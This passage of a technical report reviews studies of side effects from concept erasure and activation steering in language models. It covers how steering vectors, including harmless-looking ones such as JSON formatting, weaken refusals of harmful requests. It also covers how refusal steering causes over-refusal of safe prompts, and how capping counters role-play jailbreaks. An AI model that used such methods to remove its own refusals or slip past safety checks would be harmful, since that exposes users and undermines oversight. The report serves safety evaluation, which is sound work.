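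Erasing a concept can also damage concepts that don't resemble it. When Amara and colleagues erased "lock", recognition of keys fell from 98 percent to between 30 and 83 percent, depending on the method. Locks and keys look nothing alike, but they often appear together in pictures and texts.

Many researchers have suspected a less orderly kind of sharing called superposition, in which a network with too few neurons (the single units within a layer) makes unrelated concepts overlap where they interfere least. Erasing a concept could then damage almost anything. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarises the claim as follows: about 90 percent of neurons have one main job if one counts their positive and negative activations separately.

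Research at Anthropic points the same way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as at what activates it. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel, which seem unrelated until one sees that it adds the name "John" both times. (The program is called John the Ripper.)

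Deleting that neuron's contribution so that the model forgets the program could also damage its answer about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. Erasing a fact could therefore damage what the model knows about related concepts, even if no neuron mixes unrelated ones.

Concept erasure also usually acts on the activations passed between layers, where the contributions of many neurons add up. A model has more neurons than these activations have coordinates, so the directions the neurons write in must overlap somewhat. How much this matters depends on how many neurons are active together. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many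 as the smallest.

The neuron studies make it less likely that arbitrary mixing explains most of the damage. The EraseBench pattern, in which erasure harmed tigers and keys but not balloons, is consistent with those studies. The tests on photographs cannot settle the question, because Avitan and colleagues use correlation between labels to estimate overlap inside the model. A decisive test would compare pairs of concepts that are equally correlated in the data but overlap to different degrees in the activations.

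## Which other behaviours change when a model is steered?

You have to run an edited model and score its answers to learn how the edit changes what it writes. Ong and colleagues did this with three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, steering them along one behaviour at a time and measuring the effect on 66 others.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

The list covers 67 behaviours across general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, including asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed the usual steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of these vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. They steered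 only with those vectors but checked for side effects on all 67 behaviours.

Each model answered 96 prompts of six kinds, such as ambiguous requests, coding problems and angry messages to customer support. The variety matters because a side effect shows up only on prompts that call for the affected behaviour. It is hard to tell from an answer to a coding question, for example, whether a model has become less empathetic. For every direction, Ong and colleagues found the range of steering strengths at which the text stayed fluent, then sampled four answers per prompt at each of five strengths in that range. This came to about 128,000 answers per model.

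Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on every behaviour, nearly always from 1 to 4. Let $s_{jp}(\alpha)$ be the score for behaviour $j$ on prompt $p$ at steering strength $\alpha$. Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line through the 20 scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes over the $P$ prompts:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_p\frac{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)\,s_{jp}(\alpha)}{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2}.$$

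The result is one entry in a cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour $i$ and a column for each measured behaviour $j$. The total shift in the score is the slope times the width of the range of steering strengths.

A straight line describes the relationship between steering strength and side effects fairly well, so doubling the strength roughly doubles the side effects as long as the model's output stays fluent. A formal test rejected the straight line for 12 to 23 percent of the prompts, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance, but a curve typically explained only 6 to 8 percentage points more of the variation.

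As a control, Ong and colleagues steered in a random direction. Scores changed by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The control was small and used a single random seed, but it suggests that moving activations isn't enough by itself to change the judge's scores.

A second judge from a different model family ranked answers almost identically, but it is less certain that people would give the same scores. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. Agreement with the judge met the standard set in advance for only four of the behaviours.

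### One broad pattern and many smaller effects

Steering significantly changed 33 percent of the other behaviours tested in Gemma-3-4B and about 50 percent in the other two models. That is 22 to 33 side effects for each direction. The median significant shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale.

This median leaves out effects below about 0.1 points, which are too small to detect. It also spans the range from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification, so going from no steering to full strength in one direction would move the score by about half as much. A typical side effect is therefore small, but some are large. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (offering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. Steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points. In the two larger models, the strongest tenth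 of the significant effects exceeded three quarters of a point.

A single pattern, from elaborate answers to terse ones, explained about 64 percent of the variance in the matrix. A direction that raises initiative also tends to raise the use of examples and step-by-step teaching, and to lower brevity and punchiness. Answer length accounted for at most 19 percent of the variance, so the pattern doesn't seem to come simply from the judge giving longer answers higher scores. In unsteered text, the largest pattern explained only about 10 percent, so the behaviours don't normally vary together this strongly. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) also reports significant changes in the discourse of steered text, across three models and 11 data sets.

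The pattern accounts for most of the total size of the side effects, but removing it leaves about half of the individual effects largely unchanged. In the two Gemma models, effects on the core safety behaviours lay mostly outside the pattern. An engineer who checks only whether a steered model has become wordier could therefore miss a change in how it handles dangerous requests.

### Predicting side effects before steering

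Steering one behaviour can affect a second differently from how steering the second affects the first. Among the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 percent had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Engineers commonly check the angle between two steering directions and expect side effects if it is small, but this check can't detect such differences because the angle is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

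The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23 percent of the variance in side effects. Similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusals either, so an engineer can't assume that a direction nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction is safe.

Opposite signs are possible because the direction that produces a behaviour need not be the direction in which the behaviour shows. Take an invented model with two-dimensional activations:

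| Behaviour | Steering direction | Formula for its score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | first number minus second |
| B | (0, 1) | first number plus second |

Steering towards A raises the scores for both A and B by 1. Steering towards B raises B's score by 1 but lowers A's by 1. The two steering directions are perpendicular, so someone comparing them would predict no side effects.

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method makes the same distinction. For every behaviour $j$, they train a linear probe $r_j$ to predict the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. They also fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. The forecast for steering along $v_i$ is

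$$\hat M_{ij}=\langle Wv_i,\,r_j\rangle.$$

$W$ carries the steering vector forward through the network, and the probe estimates its effect. Both are trained on 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, so forecasting the effect doesn't require any steered text.

The evaluation used held-out effects on the 37 to 46 behaviours that probes could recognise reliably. In the tenth of cases where the method predicted the largest side effects, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68 to 78 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common change was right in 50 to 58 percent of cases.

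The forecasts are useful but far too weak to serve as a safety check. The flagged tenth contained only about a fifth of the largest side effects. In the same kind of test, comparing steering directions predicted the sign correctly 66 to 75 percent of the time, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The new method ranked side effects better overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain similarity. Repeating the measurements would give a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Looking up which behaviours usually change most under steering is a better way to find the largest effects, but it requires someone to have measured those changes already.

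### Side effects on safety behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested fewer behaviours but used established safety tests. Their benchmark combines 18 data sets on refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination (made-up or contradictory claims), social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce bias, reduce hallucination or, as a test of robustness, remove refusals.

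If $y_d$ is a model's score on data set $d$ before steering and $y_d'$ its score afterwards, the side effects on the $n$ data sets outside the target area are

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_d (y_d'-y_d)^2}.$$

Siu and colleagues use "entanglement" to mean the root-mean-square change in a model's scores on other behaviours when it is steered. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out, but a moderate average can still hide a large change. If one of 16 scores moves by 40 percentage points and the rest don't change, the entanglement is only 10 points.

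Steering changed social behaviour and moral and political judgement most, by more than 10 percent on average in Llama and about 5 percent in the other models. The social tests cover flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. In the worst case, social behaviour deteriorated by 76 percent. Removing refusals lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26 percent.

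The same intervention can have opposite effects in different models, so testing one model is a poor substitute for testing another. Steering away from claims that contradict the given text made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones. Removing refusals made Llama much more likely to endorse toxic statements but hardly changed how often Qwen did so.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percent on average, perhaps partly because the main experiments excluded any steering setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may cause the side effects, but they did not test this, and Shone and Dunlap's neuron studies make that explanation less likely.

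### Harmless goals and weaker refusals

Engineers may also damage safety while trying to improve something unrelated. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it with one vector to reduce needless refusals and another to produce answers in JSON, a format that other programs can read. They derived both vectors entirely from harmless examples.

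Both vectors had the intended effect. Needless refusals fell in all three models, from 18 to 1 percent in Gemma, and the share of valid JSON answers rose by 6 to 13 percentage points. But all three models also complied more often with 400 plainly harmful requests. In Llama-3, steering against needless refusals raised compliance with these requests from 2 to 38.5 percent, although the model had refused only 2 percent of harmless prompts before steering and so had little room to improve.

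Steering Llama-2 towards JSON output raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 11.5 percent. This is more surprising than a vector against refusals also weakening the refusals one wants to keep, because the format of an answer has nothing to do with whether the request is harmful.

Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' word choices most at the start of an answer, where a refusal would normally begin. Steering also moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. They estimate that about 60 percent of the harmful requests crossed the boundary between the two, but they drew that boundary in a two-dimensional plot that distorts distances, so the estimate is unreliable.

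They explain the effect by comparing refusal to a score with a threshold. Suppose a model gives every request a harmfulness score and refuses whenever the score is above 0. Harmful requests average 2 and harmless ones −2, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Adding a fixed vector to the activations raises or lowers every score by the same amount:

| Change to every score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
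|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 69% | 0.02% |
| None | 98% | 2% |
| +1.5 | 99.98% | 31% |

The first row resembles what happened to Llama-3. The model had few needless refusals left to remove, so steering mostly removed its refusals of harmful requests.

Steering a model towards a safety goal can also make it comply with more harmful requests. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards corrigibility, the willingness to let an operator correct it or shut it down. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 28.7 to 45.0 percent. A model that defers more to its operator may also defer more to a user with bad intentions, though the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the rise.

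Some of this damage is avoidable. Aravindan and colleagues adjusted the vector so that, on harmless prompts, the later layers responded as they did under ordinary steering and, on harmful prompts, as they did without steering. The adjusted vector kept the intended effect and brought compliance with harmful prompts back to about its original level. The adjustment used only 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts, but engineers have to repeat it for every new vector and need to know which side effect they want to prevent.

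### Installing refusal

The last row of the invented example shows the opposite problem, in which stronger refusal also blocks harmless requests. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) observed this in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers looked for features that were active when the model refused a dangerous request, picked the one that raised refusals most consistently and fixed it at a high value throughout every answer.

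| Test | No steering | Feature set to 10 | Feature set to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused most safe prompts. Its MMLU score was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

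A threshold that has moved too far would explain the needless refusals but not the lower test scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that the model refused none of the questions on the knowledge and mathematics tests but got more of them wrong. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. To test whether the loss was specific to safety, they repeated the experiment with a feature for philosophy. Scores sometimes fell even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value everywhere, rather than from making the model safer.

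An instruction to consider safety before answering had milder side effects. It raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 70 percent and of safe ones to 18 percent, and left the knowledge and mathematics scores almost unchanged. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, reached a similar conclusion for a much wider range of concepts. They compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, and no activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having worse side effects overall.

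Newer methods of installing refusal still have side effects, though smaller ones. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suppressed features that supported a harmful answer and strengthened features for refusal. In Qwen3.5-4B, clear refusals of harmful requests rose from 3.7 to 63.7 percent. Accuracy fell from 50.0 to 45.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 40.0 to 35.1 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

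These averages don't reflect most of the change. Steering altered 26.4 percent of the model's answers to the same questions. Many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or cancelled out as some answers became right and others wrong. In the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, 41.3 percent of the answers changed, but both accuracy scores moved by no more than half a percentage point. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that steering has left a model's other behaviour unchanged.

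Making refusal more selective can also lose much of the safety gain. Aravindan and colleagues' ordinary refusal vector lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harmful compliance from 32.5 to 14.1 percent, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered in full from 56.3 to 38.4 percent. Their adjusted vector raised that share to 61.3 percent, above its original level, but harmful compliance was 27.5 percent, so only 5 of the 18 points of improvement remained. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested directions for several kinds of refusal, and every one raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

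### Changed behaviour without lost information

Unlike erasure and fairness repair, steering can change behaviour without destroying information. Anyone who knows the steering vector can subtract it and recover the original activations exactly. In the invented example, the harmfulness scores separate the two kinds of request just as well after a shift of 1.5 as before. The model makes more mistakes only because its threshold stays at 0. Retraining could move the threshold and undo the side effect, but steering leaves the later layers fixed.

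The limits on how much information must be lost therefore don't help predict the side effects of adding a vector. They would be zero even for the vector that made Llama-3 comply with more than a third of harmful requests. Measures of data damage are little more useful, because they measure how far a distribution has moved but not which behaviours depend on its position.

If erasing one attribute must remove some information about another, then erasing the second must also remove some information about the first. But steering one behaviour can change another even if steering the second doesn't change the first, as with thoroughness and uncertainty. Side effects can also be improvements: in Siu and colleagues' tests, one method of reducing hallucination in Llama improved some of its social behaviour.

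Fixing a feature at a high value, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is a partial exception because it overwrites the information in the feature's original value. But their autoencoder had 24,576 features, and a single feature is unlikely to have held the knowledge behind a third of the MMLU answers. More probably, the later layers received activations unlike any from training, just as the random forest received repaired records unlike those it was trained on. Retraining those layers with the feature held at that high value would test this.

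The two kinds of side effect also call for different tests. When a repair makes the total variation distance between groups small, it limits the disparity in every later decision that uses only the repaired data. No comparable number limits how much a steered model's other behaviours can change, so engineers have to decide which ones to test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) shows that even steering settings chosen to protect a particular set of capabilities can still damage others.

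## Does it help to steer weakly, or only when needed?

Engineers can reduce side effects by steering every input more weakly or by steering only some inputs. Weak steering is the counterpart of geometric repair, which moves everyone part of the way. Steering only some inputs resembles random repair, which moves randomly chosen people all the way, except that a detector picks the inputs. Weaker steering protects general ability better than it protects other behaviours. A detector can prevent most of the loss in ability if it can tell which inputs need steering.

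### What each step of strength buys

*One Vector or Many?* measures how the toxicity of two small models falls as the steering strength rises. The steering vector is the average activation for non-toxic comments minus the average for toxic ones, so a strength of 1 adds that whole difference to each activation. Each model continued 3,000 toxic prompts, and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1.

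| Strength | Gemma-2-2B: toxicity | Removed | Granite-3.1-2B: toxicity | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | – | 0.213 | – |
| 1 | 0.092 | 45% | 0.124 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.046 | 72% | 0.077 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.025 | 85% | 0.050 | 76% |

Steering at strength 1 corresponds to a complete move in fairness repair, but it left more than half of the toxicity. Engineers who want to remove most of a behaviour therefore tend to steer well past the target, and what they call weak steering may already be a complete move. In Gemma, each step roughly halved the remaining toxicity, so the first step removed more than three times as much as the third.

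The side effect is a loss of fluency. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and it is usually low for fluent text. Steering at strength 3 raised the median perplexity of the continuations by 33 percent in Gemma and 36 percent in Granite.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compared adding a plain difference of averages with Activation Transport, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues that fits a separate line to each coordinate. Activation Transport was gentler in Llama-3.1-8B. It lowered toxicity from 0.218 to 0.199, raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 43 to 51 percent, and left perplexity almost unchanged. Adding the difference of averages lowered toxicity to 0.152 and raised that share to 61 percent, but it also raised perplexity by about 6 percent.

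Activation Transport's side effects may depend on the text used to measure them. In published tests of this family of methods on Gemma-2-2B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 1.5 to 7.2 percent. *One Vector or Many?* reports a rise of 24 to 26 percent on other human-written text, with three such methods applied at full strength in every layer. Perplexity may have risen less on Wikipedia text because many of the comments used to fit the maps came from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

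### Which costs shrink faster than the strength

Halving a geometric repair cuts the squared movement to a quarter. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives a similar law for cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise in training. This loss is high when a model gives little probability to the token that comes next.

In their simplified model, steering at strength $\alpha$ raises the score of every token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, where $M(z)$ is larger for tokens associated with the intended concept. Let $p(z)$ be the model's probability for a token in some context and $q(z)$ the token's actual frequency there. The added loss is then

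$$\log\sum_z p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}-\alpha\sum_z q(z)M(z)\;\approx\;\alpha\,\big(E_p[M]-E_q[M]\big)+\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(M).$$

$E_p[M]$ is the average of $M$ under the model's probabilities, and $E_q[M]$ is its average under the actual frequencies. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that training was perfect, so $p$ equals $q$ and the linear term disappears. Halving a small steering strength then cuts the added loss to a quarter.

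They conclude that steering always harms overall performance, but this depends on the loss having no linear term in steering strength. If a model gives joyful words too little probability in some kind of text, a weak push towards joy lowers the loss on that text. The quadratic law is therefore most plausible for text like the training data. On a million tokens of web text, the loss of all eleven models they tested rose with both positive and negative steering, as the law predicts.

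Wolf, Wies and colleagues had already argued in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) that helpfulness falls with the square of the steering strength, while the intended behaviour improves in proportion to it. They define helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer and assume that steering adds random noise to the scores of right and wrong answers. But their theorem gives only an upper limit on helpfulness. The loss could be larger than quadratic, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that weak steering reduces helpfulness only slightly.

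Their result for the intended behaviour is a lower limit. If $B_0$ is the behaviour's score before steering, from −1 for always bad to 1 for always good, the score at strength $r$ is at least

$$\tanh\big(k\,r+\operatorname{artanh}B_0\big),$$

where $k$ depends on the model and the vector. At first this limit rises at a rate of $k(1-B_0^2)$. For a model that misbehaves 75 percent of the time, $B_0$ is −0.5 and the rate is $0.75k$. For one that misbehaves 99 percent of the time, the rate is only about $0.04k$, so weak steering may achieve very little against a firmly established behaviour.

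Neither theory covers side effects on other behaviours, but this report's own argument suggests that these don't shrink quadratically as steering gets weaker. Adding the same vector to every activation is like changing a constant inside the network. If a small change of this kind reduced the average training loss, training would probably have made it already, so the loss should be nearly flat around the trained model. But there is no reason for brevity or the use of examples to be flat at the same point. If steering increases such a behaviour at all, a small step should increase it roughly in proportion.

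Halving the strength then halves both the side effect and the intended effect, so their ratio stays the same. Ong and colleagues found that most of their cross-effects were nearly linear, which fits this argument.

The earlier invented example of refusal shows both laws at once. In it, harmful requests score 2 on average and harmless ones −2, and the model refuses any request that scores above 0, the threshold that minimises the sum of the two error rates. The table shows the effect of raising every score:

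| Added to every score | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.28% | 2.28% | 4.55% |
| 0.25 | 1.22% | 4.01% | 5.23% |
| 0.5 | 0.62% | 6.68% | 7.30% |

The smaller shift adds 0.68 percentage points to the sum of error rates, about a quarter of the 2.75 points that the larger shift adds. But it raises needless refusals by 1.7 points, about 40 percent of the larger shift's 4.4-point increase. Someone who looked only at the total would therefore underestimate how much weak steering changes the model's treatment of harmless requests.

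### Where the curves break

These laws describe small moves. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers expressing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The lower end of this curve is close to exponential, which would explain why each step roughly halved Gemma's toxicity. The curves were less regular for difficult concepts such as lying, and some irregularities came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the judge at first counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil.

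At very high strengths, the added vector dominates the activation and the loss levels off, but the model is useless because its output no longer depends on the prompt.

Ability can collapse well before that point. In O'Brien and colleagues' refusal experiment, raising the feature's value from 10 to 12 more than tripled the drop in MMLU score, whereas a quadratic law predicts an increase of only 44 percent. The quadratic law is therefore a poor guide to how far an engineer can safely raise the steering strength.

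Bhandari and Wade (*Steering Under Compression*, 2026) compare models at equal effect rather than equal strength. They steered the sentiment of three models and, in most runs, chose the strength that gave half of the largest effect they could obtain. This lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, by about 2 to 5 percentage points. They switched to a weaker effect whenever the loss exceeded 10 points, so their results could not have shown a very large loss, but they seldom had to switch.

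When Bhandari and Wade steered toward longer answers, Qwen2.5-7B's median answer grew smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens, but at higher strengths answers ran on until they hit the length limit. Steering toward shorter answers cut length by at most 12 to 30 percent across the four models before they abruptly produced nothing. Average length gave little warning of this, so Bhandari and Wade recommend monitoring how often answers fail to end properly.

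The safe range also differed between models. In Qwen, the added vector could be only about 15 percent as long as a typical activation before failures appeared at the next strengths tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, it could reach 85 percent when used to lengthen answers. A strength that is weak for one model may therefore be too strong for another, even after adjusting for activation size.

A benchmark can also fail to show the damage from steering. Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token at each step. On MMLU, the model reads a question and answers in a single step, so it was steered only once, and accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength. When they steered all tokens of the question, accuracy fell from 80 to 36 percent. Tests that require long written answers are more informative because steering acts at every step and its effects can accumulate.

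Many users compress a model's weights to save memory. With 8-bit weights, steering reduced accuracy about as much as it did in the uncompressed models for the same steering effect. With 4-bit weights, the evidence was inconclusive. 4-bit compression alone lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 percentage points, far more than sentiment steering did.

### Steering only the inputs that need it

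Steering has side effects even where there is nothing to correct. In *One Vector or Many?*, steering against toxicity at strength 3 raised perplexity by 23 to 28 percent on prompts that weren't toxic, nearly as much as on toxic ones. A lower strength would raise perplexity less but leave more toxicity where steering is needed.

Suppose a detector flags a share $t$ of the inputs that need steering and a share $f$ of those that don't. If inputs within each group respond alike, steering only the flagged inputs gives a fraction $t$ of the benefit of steering every input and a fraction $f$ of the damage to inputs that don't need it. Steering a random fraction $\lambda$ of inputs makes both shares equal $\lambda$, so it reduces benefit and damage in the same proportion. A detector is useful to the extent that $t$ exceeds $f$.

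Someone who wants a harmful answer can also get around random steering by asking again, whereas a bank can randomly repair an applicant's record once and keep the result. If the model steered half of its answers at random, five attempts would produce at least one unsteered answer 97 percent of the time. A detector gives the same result on the same input, though anyone who finds wording that it misses can keep using it.

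Conditional activation steering, developed by Lee and colleagues, applies a vector only when a detector finds a given condition. Dalili and colleagues use a gradual version, which they call a support gate. It reduces the steering strength for prompts unlike the examples used to fit the method. They compute a score for how unfamiliar the prompt's last activation is, and find the share $r$ of reference prompts with a lower score. The gate multiplies the steering strength by

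$$g=\min\Big(1,\;\frac{1-r}{1-p}\Big).$$

With $p=0.7$, the most familiar 70 percent of reference prompts receive full steering. For the remaining 30 percent, the strength falls steadily to zero as familiarity decreases. Prompts like the reference prompts therefore receive 85 percent of full strength on average.

The table compares several steering methods fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false answers, and tested on Llama-3.1-8B. It shows the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative, and accuracy on two unrelated tests. The simple gate uses only the distance to nearby examples of untruthful answers.

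| Steering | Gate | Truthful and informative | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Difference of averages | None | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Difference of averages | Simple | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| Dalili and colleagues' method | None | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| Dalili and colleagues' method | Simple | 63.6% | 47.7% | 61.6% |
| Dalili and colleagues' method | Support, $p=0.8$ | 64.8% | 48.6% | 61.6% |

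Without a gate, steering towards truthful answers nearly destroyed the model's ability to do school mathematics. The simple gate restored that ability and kept 87 percent of the gain in truthfulness from steering with the difference of averages. Random steering would lose nearly all of that gain if it protected mathematics equally well.

The detector's task was easy, however, because the mathematics and MMLU prompts included several worked examples and the TruthfulQA prompts did not. The gate may therefore have responded partly to the format. The support score was less accurate at separating TruthfulQA from Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual questions in the same format. With $p=0.7$, those questions still received half the steering strength on average. Accuracy on them was 67.1 percent without steering, 65.6 percent with $p=0.7$, and 60.3 percent with $p=0.9$.

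The gate also depends on whether the input is familiar, rather than whether it needs steering. It would not act on a false claim in an unfamiliar kind of conversation, though the claim may need correcting, and it steers a familiar question even if the model was about to answer it truthfully.

The simple gate's results depend heavily on where its threshold is set. Moving the threshold from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of the calibration distances raised Llama's score on TruthfulQA from 65.5 to 69.2 percent, but lowered its mathematics accuracy from 47.5 to 11.6 percent because too many mathematics questions passed the gate and were steered. In Mistral-7B, the stricter 98th-percentile setting blocked most of the useful steering, leaving a TruthfulQA score of 42.7 percent instead of 59.5, while mathematics accuracy held up at both settings. Engineers would have to calibrate the gate for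 each model, using inputs like those it will receive in use.

Dalili and colleagues' method also adjusts the strength for each token, pushing less on activations that already point towards truthful answers. To test this, they gave every activation the same strength factor and shortened the steps to keep the average step length the same. Truthfulness barely changed, at 75.5 percent compared with 74.8 percent with the adjustment, but the share of informative answers fell from 88.2 to 74.1 percent. Adjusting the push for each activation therefore reduced informativeness much less than a more even push of the same average size.

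Clustered transport also varies the push between tokens, by mixing the shifts of several clusters. *One Vector or Many?* proves that, whatever the transport plan, the average of these shifts, weighted by cluster size, is the ordinary steering vector. So if every token receives nearly the same mixture, the method is almost the same as ordinary steering. Tokens did receive nearly the same mixture under the settings in the released code of *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*. In tests at every layer, the two methods had equivalent effects on toxicity and perplexity.

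A version that used 32 clusters and gave the nearest ones the most influence did better. At strength 3, it left 39 percent less toxicity than the ordinary vector in Gemma and 61 percent less in Granite. Its text was less fluent than text from ordinary steering at the same strength. But its perplexity was 7 percent lower in Gemma and 12.5 percent lower in Granite than that of ordinary steering strong enough to remove as much toxicity. Most of this advantage remained after the weights were compressed to 8 or 4 bits.

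The clustered version pushed typically toxic words about as hard as the ordinary vector did and pushed function words and punctuation 11 to 17 percent less, so it does not steer only where the toxicity is. A nearly constant vector built from the same clusters also left about 30 percent less toxicity than the ordinary vector, so part of the gain may come from a better overall direction. On non-toxic prompts, the clustered version at strength 3 raised perplexity by 25 percent in Gemma and 37 percent in Granite. These increases ranged from slightly to clearly larger than the ordinary vector's.

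### Moving only activations that leave the normal range

Activation capping combines the detector and the correction in one rule. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction $v$ that separates a chatbot's usual helpful persona, the Assistant, from other characters it can play. If $h$ is an activation and $\tau$ the chosen limit, capping replaces it with

$$h-v\,\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big).$$

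Only activations below the limit move, and they move only as far as the limit, so an activation just below it hardly moves.

Suppose positions along this direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is at the 25th percentile. A fixed vector that brings an activation three standard deviations below the average up to the limit moves every activation by 2.3 standard deviations, so the mean squared movement is 5.4. Capping moves that activation by the same amount but doesn't move the three quarters of activations already above the limit, so its mean squared movement is only 0.15.

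The paper tested capping on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by making the model play a character. Capping lowered the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved test scores slightly, which suggests that small moves do not always reduce ability.

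These results come from the best of many combinations of layers and limits, so they may be somewhat optimistic. The search also summed the percentage changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. The remaining risk was considerable. Before any intervention, the prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 88 percent of the time across the three models. A 60 percent reduction from the lower figure would leave 26 percent.

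Capping was less selective than the term "normal range" implies. The best limit was the 25th percentile of a collection that included both ordinary answers and role-play, and the average ordinary answer was close to that limit. If ordinary answers are spread evenly around their average, about half would fall below the limit and be moved. The lack of measured damage may be due as much to the short distance these answers moved as to the detector's accuracy.

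Position along the axis also predicts harm imperfectly. In Qwen 3 32B, it correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model later gave harmful answers. Playing an angel moved the model about as far from the Assistant as playing a demon did, so capping would restrain both roles, even though the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

Activation capping and the support gate treat unusual activations in opposite ways. Capping moves an activation because it is outside the normal range, whereas the gate leaves it alone because the steering method was not fitted for it. Both can be sensible, since capping returns activations to a known range, while the truthfulness method would push them in a direction learned from a narrow set of questions. But both depend on what the engineer counted as normal during calibration.

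That range can differ between groups of users. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary answers in some language lie below the English limit, capping moves them constantly, even when nothing is wrong. Speakers of that language would then experience side effects that a test in English could not reveal.

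## What is different when the target is an unsafe disposition?

Fairness repair succeeds when nobody can read the attribute from the data any more. Safety work on language models usually aims to stop a behaviour instead. As Singh and colleagues warned about toxicity, a model needs to recognise harm to avoid it.

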